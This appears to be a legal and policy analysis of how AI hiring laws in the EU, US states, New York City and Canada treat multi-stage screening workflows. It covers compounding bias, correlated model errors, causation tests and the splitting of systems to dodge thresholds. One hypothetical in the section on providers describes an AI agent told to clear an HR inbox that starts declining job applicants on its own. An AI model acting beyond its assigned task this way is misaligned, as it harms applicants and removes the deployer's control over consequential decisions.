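### Steps 1 and 4 of the hiring workflow

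Stricter tests tend to miss the first step, which turns CVs into structured fields, and the fourth, which summarises applicants for the recruiter.

If the employer were a Canadian federal department, copying dates and job titles into a database would be close to the clerical work that the directive excludes. The directive would cover software that decides whether "shift supervisor" counts as management experience, because that software replaces a judgement. California's employment regulations probably cover both uses, because the fields help determine whom the filter removes. The employer could argue that the tool is "similar" to a database, but winning that argument would save it only a little data storage.

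The Fair Credit Reporting Act would not normally apply to step 1, since the information comes from the applicant. In Australia, step 1 is unlikely to be a key factor, because copying a date resembles working out someone's age. Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) warned that the Australian test may be hard to apply to decisions made in several stages. This is such a decision, because a misread date in step 1 may cause the filter to reject someone. Whether step 1 meets the test makes little difference here, because the employer must disclose the filter anyway, along with the kinds of personal information it uses, which will include the employment history that step 1 extracted.

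Canada's rule for summaries is much simpler than Colorado's or the EU's. Its guide expressly covers summaries of client information that officers use to determine eligibility, so nobody has to decide whether "limited leadership experience" is a fact or an inference. A summary that leaves out the reason for a career break is also covered. California's employment regulations apply too, because a summary facilitates the recruiter's decision. If the software describes women's experience less favourably, the stored summaries may later help a rejected applicant prove it.

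Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to an AI summary depends on what the software summarised. The act normally doesn't cover a summary of the applicant's own CV. If the software condenses a background check, the employer's duties under the act apply even if the recruiter sees only the summary, because the act refers to the *information* in the report.

In Australia, whether an employer must disclose its use of AI summaries depends on what the recruiter read. HopgoodGanim Lawyers explain that summarising a document generally triggers the duty only if someone uses the output to make or substantially inform a significant decision. The employer should therefore disclose their use if the recruiter rejects people after reading only the summaries, but probably need not if she reads every CV and uses the summaries to remember who is who.

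## How small AI contributions add up across a workflow

If a recruiter uses AI summaries only to remember which candidate is which, the summaries have little influence on her decision. But she sees those candidates only after software has extracted details from the applications and filtered and ranked the applicants. Each step may have a small effect, but together they can determine who gets the job. Whether a legal threshold covers that combined effect depends on whether it applies to each output separately or to the workflow as a whole, because a lawyer who examines one output at a time may find nothing large enough to count.

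### The arithmetic of five small steps

Suppose the employer replaces its single filter with five, for experience, qualifications, location, availability and salary expectations. Each rejects 20% of the people who reach it. The first leaves 800 of the 1,000 applicants, and the others leave 640, 512, 410 and 328 (1,000 × 0.8⁵). No filter rejects more than 200 people, but together they reject 672 before a recruiter reads any CVs.

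Small differences between groups multiply in the same way. Under the US four-fifths guideline, regulators may investigate an employer if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gap must also be statistically significant.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and each of five filters passes 80% of the men and 76% of the women. The ratio at each filter is 0.95, well above the guideline. After all five, 164 men and 127 women remain, and the ratio has fallen to 0.77 (0.95⁵). With 500 people in each group, the gap at the first filter is not statistically significant, but the gap over the whole chain is. An auditor who checked each filter separately would find nothing to investigate.

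These figures are illustrative and assume that the filters are independent, meaning an applicant who passes one is no more likely than others in the same group to pass the next. Real filters often overlap, particularly if they run on the same model.

### What a shared model changes

If all five filters would reject the same 20% of the original 1,000 applicants, 800 would remain instead of 328, and the ratio between women and men would stay at 0.95. So when an applicant has to pass every step, overlap between the steps reduces the compounding.

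Overlap among AI outputs does harm when an employer relies on them to check one another. Suppose five AI tools can each flag an applicant as unsuitable, the employer rejects anyone with three or more flags, and each tool wrongly flags one suitable applicant in ten. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the employer wrongly rejects about 9 of every 1,000 suitable applicants. If they all make the same mistakes, it wrongly rejects 100. A manager who sees five flags may then mistake one repeated error for five separate pieces of evidence.

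AI tools bought from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus an expected 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

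The overlap also affects people who apply to several employers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models from ten providers before and after *post-training*, the later stage of training that makes a model more useful. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, partly because the models had become better at matching skills to jobs. But eight of the ten had also shifted against older applicants.

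Bommasani and colleagues found a similar pattern in real decisions. They studied 4 million applications that passed through pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants with online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. To check whether these people were just unsuitable, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of 939 applicants. Every applicant in the sample was recommended by at least 52 models.

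### Why removing one output at a time fails

Lawyers usually test whether something caused a result by asking whether the result would have happened without it. The strict reading of Colorado's phrase "affects the outcome" depends on this *but-for test*. When several outputs support the same decision, the test can lead to the strange conclusion that none of them caused it, because the decision would have been the same without any one of them.

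Suppose an employer rejects anyone with at least three of five flags, and an applicant has all five. Removing any one flag would leave her with four, so she would still be rejected. Under the but-for test, no single flag caused her rejection, although with no flags she would have remained under consideration.

In *Causation* (2016), Wright and Puppe argue that the but-for test is inadequate even though it dominates law, philosophy and economics. They prefer the NESS test, under which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Richard Wright proposed the test in 1985, building on work by the legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J.L. Mackie.

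The test works as follows for the first flag:

1. Find a set of conditions that actually occurred and was enough for the result. The first, second and third flags are such a set, because three flags mean rejection.
2. Take the first flag out of the set. Two flags remain, and two are not enough.
3. The first flag was therefore necessary for that set to be sufficient, so it was a cause.

There are ten possible sets of three flags, and each flag belongs to six of them. All five flags are therefore causes.

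The NESS test establishes that a flag contributed, but not how much. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) offers a measure. An output's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that output alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote for the winner became decisive. Each of the winner's voters therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, compared with 1 in a 6–5 election.

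For the applicant with five flags, any one flag would become decisive only if two others were removed, so N is 2 and each flag's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

| Flags raised (three mean rejection) | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| 5 | No | Yes | 1/3 |

The five flags in the last row add up to 5/3, so these fractions are not shares of the decision. They would also make a poor legal threshold if a court applied them to one flag at a time. An employer could reduce each flag's responsibility to 1/9 by raising eleven flags instead of five while still rejecting people at three. A court can avoid this by treating the AI flags as one combined output. The rejection depends directly on that output, so the output's degree of responsibility is 1 however many flags it contains.

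Both methods also handle sequential steps. Suppose the filter rejects someone whom the ranking would have put near the bottom anyway. Under the but-for test, the filter did not cause her rejection, because the ranking would have led to the same result. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock breaks it. By their reasoning, the filter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and the ranking has none, since it was never applied to her. That seems right, and it means she can demand an explanation of the filter without first proving that she would have survived the ranking.

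Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts increasingly accept it once they know of it. Wright is not a neutral judge of his own theory's success, but Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, a critical assessment, called his work the most successful and influential in its area in recent years.

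For AI law, the NESS test counts too many things as causes. A job advert, an applicant's own typing error and software that copied a date correctly can each be a necessary element of a sufficient set. A legislature that adopted the test would still need a second condition about the size of the effect, which Colorado's act already has. The NESS test could give "affects the outcome" a precise meaning in that act, and regulators could then judge the size of the AI outputs' combined effect.

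### Research on decisions made in stages

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale described the problem for European law in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). They identified five complications in applying Article 22 of the GDPR to profiling with several stages, which Mireille Hildebrandt explains in a review for Jotwell. All five arise in the hiring workflow:

- A process can have adequate human input in general and none for some people. The recruiter's careful reading of 50 files does nothing for the other 950 applicants.
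- It is unclear where the decision takes place. A rejection could date from the filter, the ranking or the manager's signature.
- A ranking could cost any applicant the job but actually costs only some of them. Article 22 might cover everyone the software ranked, or only those who lost out.
- An early automated step can rule out later results. However carefully the manager reviews the finalists, she can't hire someone the filter removed.
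- Lawyers who concentrate on the final step may overlook how earlier steps shaped the choice.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. The SCHUFA judgment has since established that producing a score can itself be a decision, at least where a lender draws strongly on that single score. The judgment is less helpful to an applicant when five outputs each moved them slightly down the list.

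In a related computer science paper, *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) call a system fair if it gives similar chances to people who are similar for the task in question. They prove that parts that are fair on their own do not necessarily make a fair whole. A designer can also combine seemingly unfair parts into a fair system. Testing each part alone therefore can't establish whether the whole is fair.

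One of Dwork and Ilvento's examples has two groups. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing a test. In group A, half the people are certain to pass and the other half have a 50% chance, so the group's average is also 75%. If people need to pass only one of two such tests, like students who need a place at one college, the success rates are about 94% for group B and 88% for group A.

Hiring filters usually work the other way, because an applicant must pass all of them. With five filters in a row in the same example, about 52% of group A gets through but only 24% of group B. An auditor who tested each filter on all the applicants would still find the same pass rate for both groups. Individuals with a 100%, 75% or 50% chance of passing each filter have a 100%, 24% or 3% chance of passing all five. That may be acceptable if the filters measure ability well, but if they measure how closely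 a CV fits a template, an applicant with a modest disadvantage at each filter will almost certainly be rejected.

The best evidence from a real workflow is Galdón-Clavell's (2026) audit of recruitment at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches jobseekers with employers. The agency's analysts search for candidates with a commercial platform, review the results and send employers a shortlist. The audit, reported in *Applied and Filtered*, covered seven stages of recruitment and about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022.

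Across the whole system, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, the ratio was 0.79. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit like New York City's, which covers the tool but not the surrounding process, would have missed these gaps.

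The audit doesn't show what caused the differences. It had no data on candidates' skills or experience, and a quarter of the records didn't include gender. The platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates could all have contributed, and Galdón-Clavell couldn't separate their effects with the records available. The audit is strong evidence that an overall figure can hide large differences, but weak evidence about how much the software added to them.

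Some employers may soon replace several of these stages with AI *agents*, programs that carry out a task in many steps and pass work to one another. Research so far suggests that nobody can predict how biased a group of agents will be from the bias of each agent alone. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) compared models making financial decisions in groups with the same models working alone. The groups often reduced bias slightly, but in the worst cases they increased it up to tenfold.

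*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted biased instructions in three pipelines. The bias spread between agents and changed the overall results in ways that the individual agents' behaviour did not explain. Because the researchers planted the bias, the experiments don't show how often this would happen at an ordinary employer. Even so, a provider has little excuse for testing only the individual agents and not the whole pipeline.

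### *Connecticut v. Teal*

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows why a court should look at more than the final result. Connecticut required welfare department employees to pass a written exam before it would consider them for permanent promotion to supervisor. According to the oral argument transcript, 26 of 48 black candidates passed (54%), as did 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The black candidates' pass rate was 0.68 times the white candidates' rate.

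The state then chose from those who had passed. In the end it promoted 22.9% of the black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and it argued that this was a complete defence. The trial court agreed, but the US Supreme Court did not. It held that a balanced "bottom line" does not stop employees from bringing a discrimination claim over one stage, or give the employer a defence to it. Winnie Teal, one of the employees who sued, had already done the supervisor's job provisionally for almost two years, but failing the exam ruled her out however many other black candidates were promoted.

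*Teal* helps someone who can point to one bad stage, but not the women in the earlier example, who face five filters with a ratio of 0.95 each and a combined ratio of 0.77. Under Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, a plaintiff whose claim is based on unequal results has to identify "a particular employment practice" that caused them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, interprets this strictly and would require proof that the practice itself, not "other employer practices", caused the disparity.

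Under an exception Congress enacted in 1991, a court may treat the whole decision-making process as one practice if the person suing shows that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". This could help someone rejected by a single AI product that combines many signals internally. It helps less against five filters with separate logs, because those are easy to separate. An employer that logs each filter separately may therefore have a stronger defence than one that uses a single product, even if the combined effect is the same.

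The four-fifths guideline may not last. The Office of Legal Counsel also concluded that the federal guidelines containing it are unconstitutional, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned a final rule in November 2026 to rescind their interpretive parts, according to the National Law Review. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an article by an employment law firm, points out that employers would still be liable for unequal results without the guidelines, because that liability does not depend on them.

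### Whether each type of test allows addition

The laws on automated decisions differ in how easily a lawyer can count several contributions together.

| Type of test | What it applies to | Can contributions count together? |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated (GDPR) | A decision | Only if a court treats the steps as one decision |
| Human involvement (California's privacy rules) | Technology that replaces a human decision | Makes little difference, because the reviewer's conduct settles the matter |
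| Comparative weight (New York City) | A score or other simplified output | Unclear |
| Effect on the outcome (Colorado) | An output | Unclear, but one output may be enough |
| High-risk list (EU AI Act) | An AI system | Seldom necessary for a listed use |
| Assistance (Canada) | An automated decision system | Not necessary for coverage |

Counting AI scores together matters most in New York, where an employer can weight five AI scores at 16% each and an interviewer's rating at 20%, then argue that no AI score has the greatest weight. Under the GDPR, counting them together would help an applicant only if human involvement were missing. If a recruiter properly considers five AI outputs and the CV, the decision is probably not solely automated, even if the outputs together largely explain her choice.

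California's privacy rules have the same limit. A recruiter who reviews a score also has to consider "other relevant information", and her employer could argue that the AI summary and the AI interview analysis qualify. Each AI output would then help to show that she had properly reviewed the others. That argument should fail, because she would still have seen none of the original information.

In Colorado, a lawyer seldom needs to add outputs together under a low threshold, because each of the five flags would count on its own. Deciding which contributions she can count at all is harder. If two of the five flags come from tools that only summarise or organise information, the act may exclude them, even though they also affected what the recruiter knew.

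The EU's list classifies ranking and filtering tools as high-risk based on their intended use, regardless of how much they influence a decision, so there is usually no need to work out how their contributions add up. The combined effect matters when providers claim an exemption for small tools, and the European Commission's draft guidelines would assess some combined systems as a whole.

Canada's directive covers any system that assists an officer's judgement, so it applies without anyone having to add contributions together. But a department completes a separate impact assessment for each system. Five systems could each score low enough for Level I, where the directive requires no notice to the public, even if together they determine who gets a benefit. Even a law with a very low threshold can therefore fail to account for combined effects when its duties depend on a score for each system.

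When deciding whether the law applies, it seems best to assess the refusal as a whole, because the applicant loses one job however many AI outputs contributed. *Teal* is a good reason to examine each stage as well, since a stage can unfairly end someone's chances even when the overall hiring results are balanced.

### Records for measuring the joint effect

An employer can't measure a combined effect unless it can follow each applicant through the whole workflow. Barcelona Activa could not do this. Galdón-Clavell found no record of the search terms its analysts chose, which filters they used, whom the searches left out or why analysts rejected particular people. Employers also did not systematically report whom they hired from a shortlist.

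For the hiring workflow, the employer would need to keep:

- one identifier for each applicant from arrival to result, including people whom the first filter removed;
- the original CV beside the fields that software extracted from it;
- each output as the recruiter or the next program received it, with the software version and, if known, the underlying model;
- the cut-offs, search terms and weights in force at the time, and the rule for combining outputs;
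- what the recruiter and the manager opened, what they decided and why;
- information on sex, race, age and so on, where the law allows it, kept away from the people who decide.

Recent research supports keeping records this detailed. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) describes a simulated hiring process in which three AI agents screen candidates and three more decide on those who pass. The simulation records the votes and the pass or fail result at each stage, so researchers can see where a disadvantage arises. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, proposes that auditors start earlier, by checking whether the software that reads CVs loses more information from some document styles or languages. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) looks for bias in AI-written summaries themselves, which an employer can check only if it has saved them.

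Logs record what happened, but the employer also needs to know what would have happened without the software. The employer can rerun the software steps with some outputs switched off, much as pymetrics reran its models for Bommasani and colleagues. Switching off only one of the five flags at a time would repeat the mistake of the but-for test, because each trial would show no effect and the employer would wrongly conclude that the flags made no difference. The employer should also switch off all five together, and ideally try every combination, since there are only 32.

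The human steps are harder to rerun, because a recruiter remembers the ranking she has seen. Instead, the employer can extend the blind check suggested earlier for the manager's decisions to a random sample of the original 1,000 applications. This requires two extra recruiters, since people sometimes disagree even without AI. If those two agree with each other much more often than either agrees with the ordinary workflow's results, the software probably causes much of the difference.

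One vacancy will rarely provide enough cases for this, so the employer has to combine several, but it should still report each type of job separately. In the pymetrics data, the overall recommendation rate for black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the four-fifths guideline. Yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test.

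The employer also needs its suppliers' help. Barcelona Activa had no access to the platform's matching logic or to any fairness tests the vendor had run. An employer that buys five products should therefore obtain the right to export their outputs and rerun old cases before signing the contracts, because a supplier has little reason to grant that right afterwards.

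## Which definitions hold when the work is split

*Splitting* means dividing a task, system or decision into parts so that each part falls below a legal threshold. For example, an employer that buys five products from five suppliers because each is the best of its kind can end up with products that are each too small for the law to cover.

### Splitting and ordinary modular design

Engineers divide software into modules for reasons unrelated to the law. They can test a small part more easily than a large one, replace it when a better one appears, and give it only the data it needs.

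*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a hospital that runs four AI systems from four vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set alarms on the ward. The fourth uses the third system's results to help allocate beds. Each system has passed its own *conformity assessment*, the AI Act's check that a high-risk system meets the requirements. Nothing in the example suggests that anyone was trying to avoid the law.

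The systems can still cause harm together. In Schnurr's example, the first vendor retrains its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarms depend on the old risk ratings, so they may now work worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

Why a company split its system and what effect the split has are separate questions. One employer may have split its hiring software to save money and another on a lawyer's advice, yet both may run identical programs and reject the same people. Some facts suggest, but don't prove, that a company wanted to avoid the law. It may never use the parts separately, it may have redesigned the system soon after a law passed, or the new design may cost more and work worse than the old one.

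### Five ways to divide the work

An employer could divide the hiring workflow in at least five ways:

1. It replaces one overall score with many minor outputs, such as five flags that each carry little weight.
2. It buys components from different vendors, so that no vendor sells a product that evaluates applicants.
3. It puts a person between two machine steps, who passes the results on without examining them.
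4. It recasts a recommendation as a summary. The software stops proposing "reject" but selects the facts that lead a reader to that conclusion.
5. It divides one decision into preliminary ones that sound routine, such as "place in queue B", until only a formality remains.

An employer can also combine these methods. Suppose it replaces its ranking software with one tool that tags skills, another that groups similar CVs and a short script that shows the recruiter the largest group first. No tool produces a ranking, but the recruiter still stops after fifty files, so the applicant whose CV appears 400th is no better off than before.

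### The Commission's draft rule on combined systems

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address splitting most directly. Under paragraph 75, several AI systems within a more complex one count as a single system if their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". The Commission says it wants to stop companies from using system design to get around the high-risk classification. A module that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption if the whole configuration influences key aspects of a listed decision. The rule also covers linked AI agents if their actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

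Paragraph 76 limits the rule by allowing a procedural or preparatory function to remain exempt if it is "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The Commission does not define "genuinely separable". If it means only that the module can run alone, almost any module qualifies. The condition about feeding outputs is more useful, because an authority can check where a module's results go.

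In the hiring workflow, a tool that books interview rooms meets both conditions. The software that turns CVs into structured fields can run alone, but its output goes to the filter, so it would probably lose its exemption. The same software could stay exempt at a company whose recruiters only search the database it produces. Its classification would then depend on what a customer connects it to, which fits poorly with the act's main rule of classifying a system by its provider's intended purpose.

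Paragraph 90 is worded more broadly still. It denies the exemption where a system belongs to a complex system with joint influence "or where" it is part of interconnected systems such as AI agents. Read literally, the second alternative does not require influence, so an agent that only books rooms would be high-risk because it exchanges messages with one that ranks applicants. The paragraph cites paragraph 72, on the meaning of "natural persons", but the Commission probably meant paragraph 75, where linked agents count only if they serve a high-risk purpose together. The final guidelines should correct the reference and repeat that condition.

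It is also unclear whether tools form "a more complex AI system" when a person connects them. Five tools joined by software easily can, but five whose results a recruiter reads on separate screens may not. The phrase "joint outputs" supports counting them together, but "configuration" and "split architectures" suggest a technical link. The uncertainty matters mainly for tools that are exempt or unlisted on their own, such as three that each write a factual summary and leave out something different. A tool intended to score or filter applicants is on the high-risk list by itself.

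The draft rule also makes an authority's work harder in these cases. An authority can classify an ordinary ranking tool from the provider's intended purpose alone, but to classify several harmless-looking tools together, it must also show that they jointly have a material influence on a decision. That requires much the same evidence as in Colorado.

### Who is the provider when an employer joins three tools

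Suppose an employer buys a program that extracts text from documents, another that measures how similar two texts are, and a third that sorts records. The vendors don't sell them for recruitment. One of the employer's programmers connects them so that the CVs most similar to the job description appear first. Under the draft rule, the result counts as one system that ranks applicants, but the rule does not identify its provider.

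The employer is the best candidate for provider. As Schnurr explains, a company can put an AI system into service for its own use, and here only the employer intended the three programs to rank applicants. Article 25 of the act could also make the employer the provider. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The employer has arguably changed the purpose of the similarity program.

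A vendor that sells the three programs as a recruitment suite is the provider of the suite, and so is a consultancy that connects them and sells the result under its own name. If three vendors each sell a tool for evaluating applicants, each vendor is the provider of a listed system, and the employer that combines them may become the provider of the combination. Schnurr finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between the component makers and whoever connects the components. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should settle that question.

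Schnurr argues that Article 25 does not suit an AI agent whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour rather than from a deliberate choice by whoever deploys it. If a manager tells an agent to fill a vacancy, the purpose is clearly the employer's, even if nobody specified how to compare candidates. But if she tells it to clear the HR inbox and it starts declining applicants, nobody chose a high-risk use. The employer should still have to answer for the refusals, since it gave the agent access to the applications and the ability to reply, but the current wording makes that result uncertain.

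An employer that wrote only the connecting code may lack the information it needs to meet a provider's duties. Article 25(4) is meant to help by requiring suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access, according to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). There is an exception for open-source suppliers.

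Article 25(2) may undermine this help. It frees a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses from a separate duty to help a customer that changes its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) contains no such release, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether the supplier must still cooperate. If it need not, a vendor could prohibit use for recruitment in its terms and leave the employer with all the duties but no information from the vendor. In April 2026, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to make breaches of the cooperation duties punishable and to extend those duties to makers of general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

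### Colorado's rule for component makers

Colorado's act is clearer about who is responsible. The maker of a component intended for covered technology is a developer under the act, so selling only part of a scoring system does not exempt a vendor.

But the clause applies only if covered technology exists, which still depends on whether "an ADMT output" materially influenced a decision. The act contains no instruction for courts to add outputs together. The European draft does combine the parts, but it does not identify who is responsible for them.

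The exception for component makers depends on whether they had "actual knowledge" that their component went into covered technology. The act's standard for updates is broader, since an update is material if the developer "knows or reasonably should know" that it will probably affect the results. A court may infer from the difference that suspicion is not enough to make a component maker responsible, which gives component makers a reason not to ask how customers use their components.

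A company that sells a text-similarity program to thousands of customers deserves some exception. Paragraph 90 of the European draft has none, so, read literally, it could make the program high-risk because of a connection its maker never heard about. Colorado's broader phrase would be a better standard for component makers too. It would protect the general vendor, but not a vendor that adapts its program for a recruitment agency and avoids asking why the agency wants it.

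Rejected applicants depend less on the component clause, because the employer owes them a notice and an explanation no matter how many vendors it uses. But the explanation may contain less, because the employer has to name the technology's developer and the kinds of data used only on request, and only to the extent that the developer has supplied the information. A component maker without actual knowledge does not have to supply anything.

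Splitting the work among vendors can also weaken a discrimination claim against them. Under the Colorado General Assembly's liability rules, a developer is liable only to the extent that its covered technology materially influenced the decision, and a court divides fault according to each party's share. Five vendors could each argue that their tool had too little influence on the decision to make them liable.

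### Whether a non-binding guideline is enough

The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind anyone and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. National authorities are nevertheless expected to follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Article 80 gives them some legal force as well. The text in the European Commission's *Article 80*, as it stood in April 2026, requires authorities to use the guidelines when they review a provider's claim to an exemption. The procedure has four main parts:

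1. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption evaluates the system.
2. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and may set a deadline.
3. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces a fine.
4. If the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements, it faces a fine for that as well.

Only the last part requires proof of purpose. A company that split its system in good faith gets a chance to correct the mistake, but one that split it to avoid the law can be fined for the misclassification itself.

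Article 80 applies only when a provider has claimed one of the exemptions for listed systems. In the example with three general programs, no vendor claimed an exemption because none thought its program was on the list, and the employer never thought of itself as a provider. An authority would therefore have to rely on its more general powers. It might not notice the case at all, because the EU database records exempt systems but does not show that a private employer has connected three general programs.

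A provider could challenge the draft rule by arguing that it adds a new category to the act. The Commission could answer that the act does not define where one AI system ends and another begins, and that the list would mean little if companies could choose the boundary. That answer is enough to support an order to comply. A court might hesitate to uphold a fine on the same basis, since companies should be able to tell from the law itself what they can be punished for. Adding a sentence on combined systems to the act would be safer.

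### How the six types of test cope

In the table, "holds" means dividing the work does not change whether the law applies. "Needs proof" means the law still applies, but only if someone can prove facts for which the employer has most of the evidence. "Doubtful" means the split may take the employer outside the law, or may remove some of its duties. "Fails" means the employer has the better argument for being outside the law.

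| Type of test | Many minor outputs | Different vendors | Nominal human step | Summary instead of recommendation | Routine preliminary decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated (GDPR) | Doubtful | Holds | Needs proof | Doubtful | Holds |
| Human involvement (California's privacy rules) | Holds | Holds | Needs proof | Needs proof | Doubtful |
| Comparative weight (New York City) | Doubtful | Fails | Needs proof | Fails | Holds |
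| Effect on the outcome (Colorado) | Doubtful | Holds | Holds | Doubtful | Holds |
| High-risk list (EU AI Act) | Holds | Doubtful | Holds | Doubtful | Holds |
| Assistance (Canada) | Holds | Doubtful | Holds | Holds | Doubtful |

Under the GDPR, an employer that splits the work among several vendors remains responsible for the result if they all process data on its instructions. Since SCHUFA, calling an early step "preliminary" gives the employer little protection, but it is unclear whether that judgment extends to five minor outputs or to a summary. A token signature does not count as real human involvement, though the applicant has to show that it was a token.

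In California, the number of outputs and vendors makes little difference, because the result depends on what the reviewer did. An applicant would need evidence that the reviewer's role was nominal or that she read only the summary. Coverage of preliminary decisions is doubtful, because the rules apply to providing or denying a job, and an employer can argue that placing someone in a queue does neither.

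**New York City.** An employer can give each minor output less weight than its heaviest human criterion, and it is unclear whether the outputs' weights can be added together. Using separate vendors strengthens the employer's case for counting the outputs separately, since the law requires an audit of each tool. A neutral summary probably isn't a "simplified output". Adding a nominal reviewer does not reduce a score's weight, but someone has to prove what that weight was. The law works well for preliminary decisions because it covers every stage at which an employer screens candidates.

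In Colorado, the employer owes applicants the same duties regardless of who made the software. According to Staney, the attorney general's rules presume material influence if the manager saw a score. A nominal review gives the employer little evidence to rebut that presumption. On the better reading, routine steps are exempt only if they lack material influence. The employer may still argue that each minor output is too small to count. It can also use the exclusions for summaries, even if a summary influences the reader by omitting facts.

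The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers every tool intended to score or filter applicants, however small its contribution and even if the process includes a human step. A filter that profiles people cannot be exempted as "preparatory". It is unclear how the Act applies to components from different vendors, because the rule on combining them is still a draft and does not identify the provider. A tool that only produces a factual summary might qualify for an exemption.

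Canada's directive applies to any system that assists an officer, including one that only writes summaries. One assessment covers all of a system's outputs. If a department splits the work among systems from different vendors, or uses a separate system for each preliminary decision, the directive still covers every system, but each is assessed separately and may score too low to trigger many duties.

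Only the Canadian test clearly still applies when an organisation replaces a recommendation with a summary. The organisation can easily make this change by altering the software's instructions, and an authority would have to compare the summaries with the original files to notice it.

### Purpose or joint effect

Legislators have dealt with splitting before. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to *structure* transactions, or arrange them "for the purpose of evading" the report. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 on Monday and the same on Tuesday commits a crime if he chose the amounts to avoid a report, but not if that is what he earned.

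In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler with a casino debt, had gone from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The court overturned his conviction because the jury had not had to find that he knew this was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intended to avoid a report.

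In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland partly because its size thresholds for environmental assessment ignored cumulative effects. EU law required an assessment of projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, but Ireland had exempted certain projects below a fixed size. Several developers could plant forests beside one another, each staying within 70 hectares over three years, and nobody would assess the whole. The European Commission did not have to prove that any developer had divided a project on purpose.

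That judgment was about how a government had set its thresholds, so it mainly matters to legislators. But in a 2008 case on Madrid's ring road, the court applied the same principle to individual roadworks. It told the Spanish court to consider how close together the projects were, how similar they were and how they interacted. Interaction is the most useful of these for software, since an authority can check whether one tool uses another's output.

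A rule for AI based on purpose would require an authority to prove that a company had divided the work to avoid the law. Internal emails or an earlier design with a single score could help prove this, and the authority would not need to measure anyone's influence on a decision. Under a rule based on joint effect, the authority would have to prove that the parts contributed to the same decision and together materially influenced it. It would need the employer's logs, and perhaps a test with all the outputs switched off, but not evidence of anyone's motives.

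Joint effect is a better basis than purpose for deciding whether the law applies. A company can give a plausible engineering reason for almost any division of software, and several vendors can create a combined effect without speaking to one another. In SCHUFA, OQ could hardly have shown that credit agencies and lenders divided the work to avoid Article 22, because agencies were selling scores to lenders long before the GDPR applied. The ruling helped her because the court considered what lenders did with the score.

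A company's purpose is a better basis for deciding its punishment than for deciding whether it must comply, and Article 80 already uses purpose that way. A company that did not realise its tools formed one system should still have to comply, but it does not deserve the same fine as a company that designed its tools to look separate.

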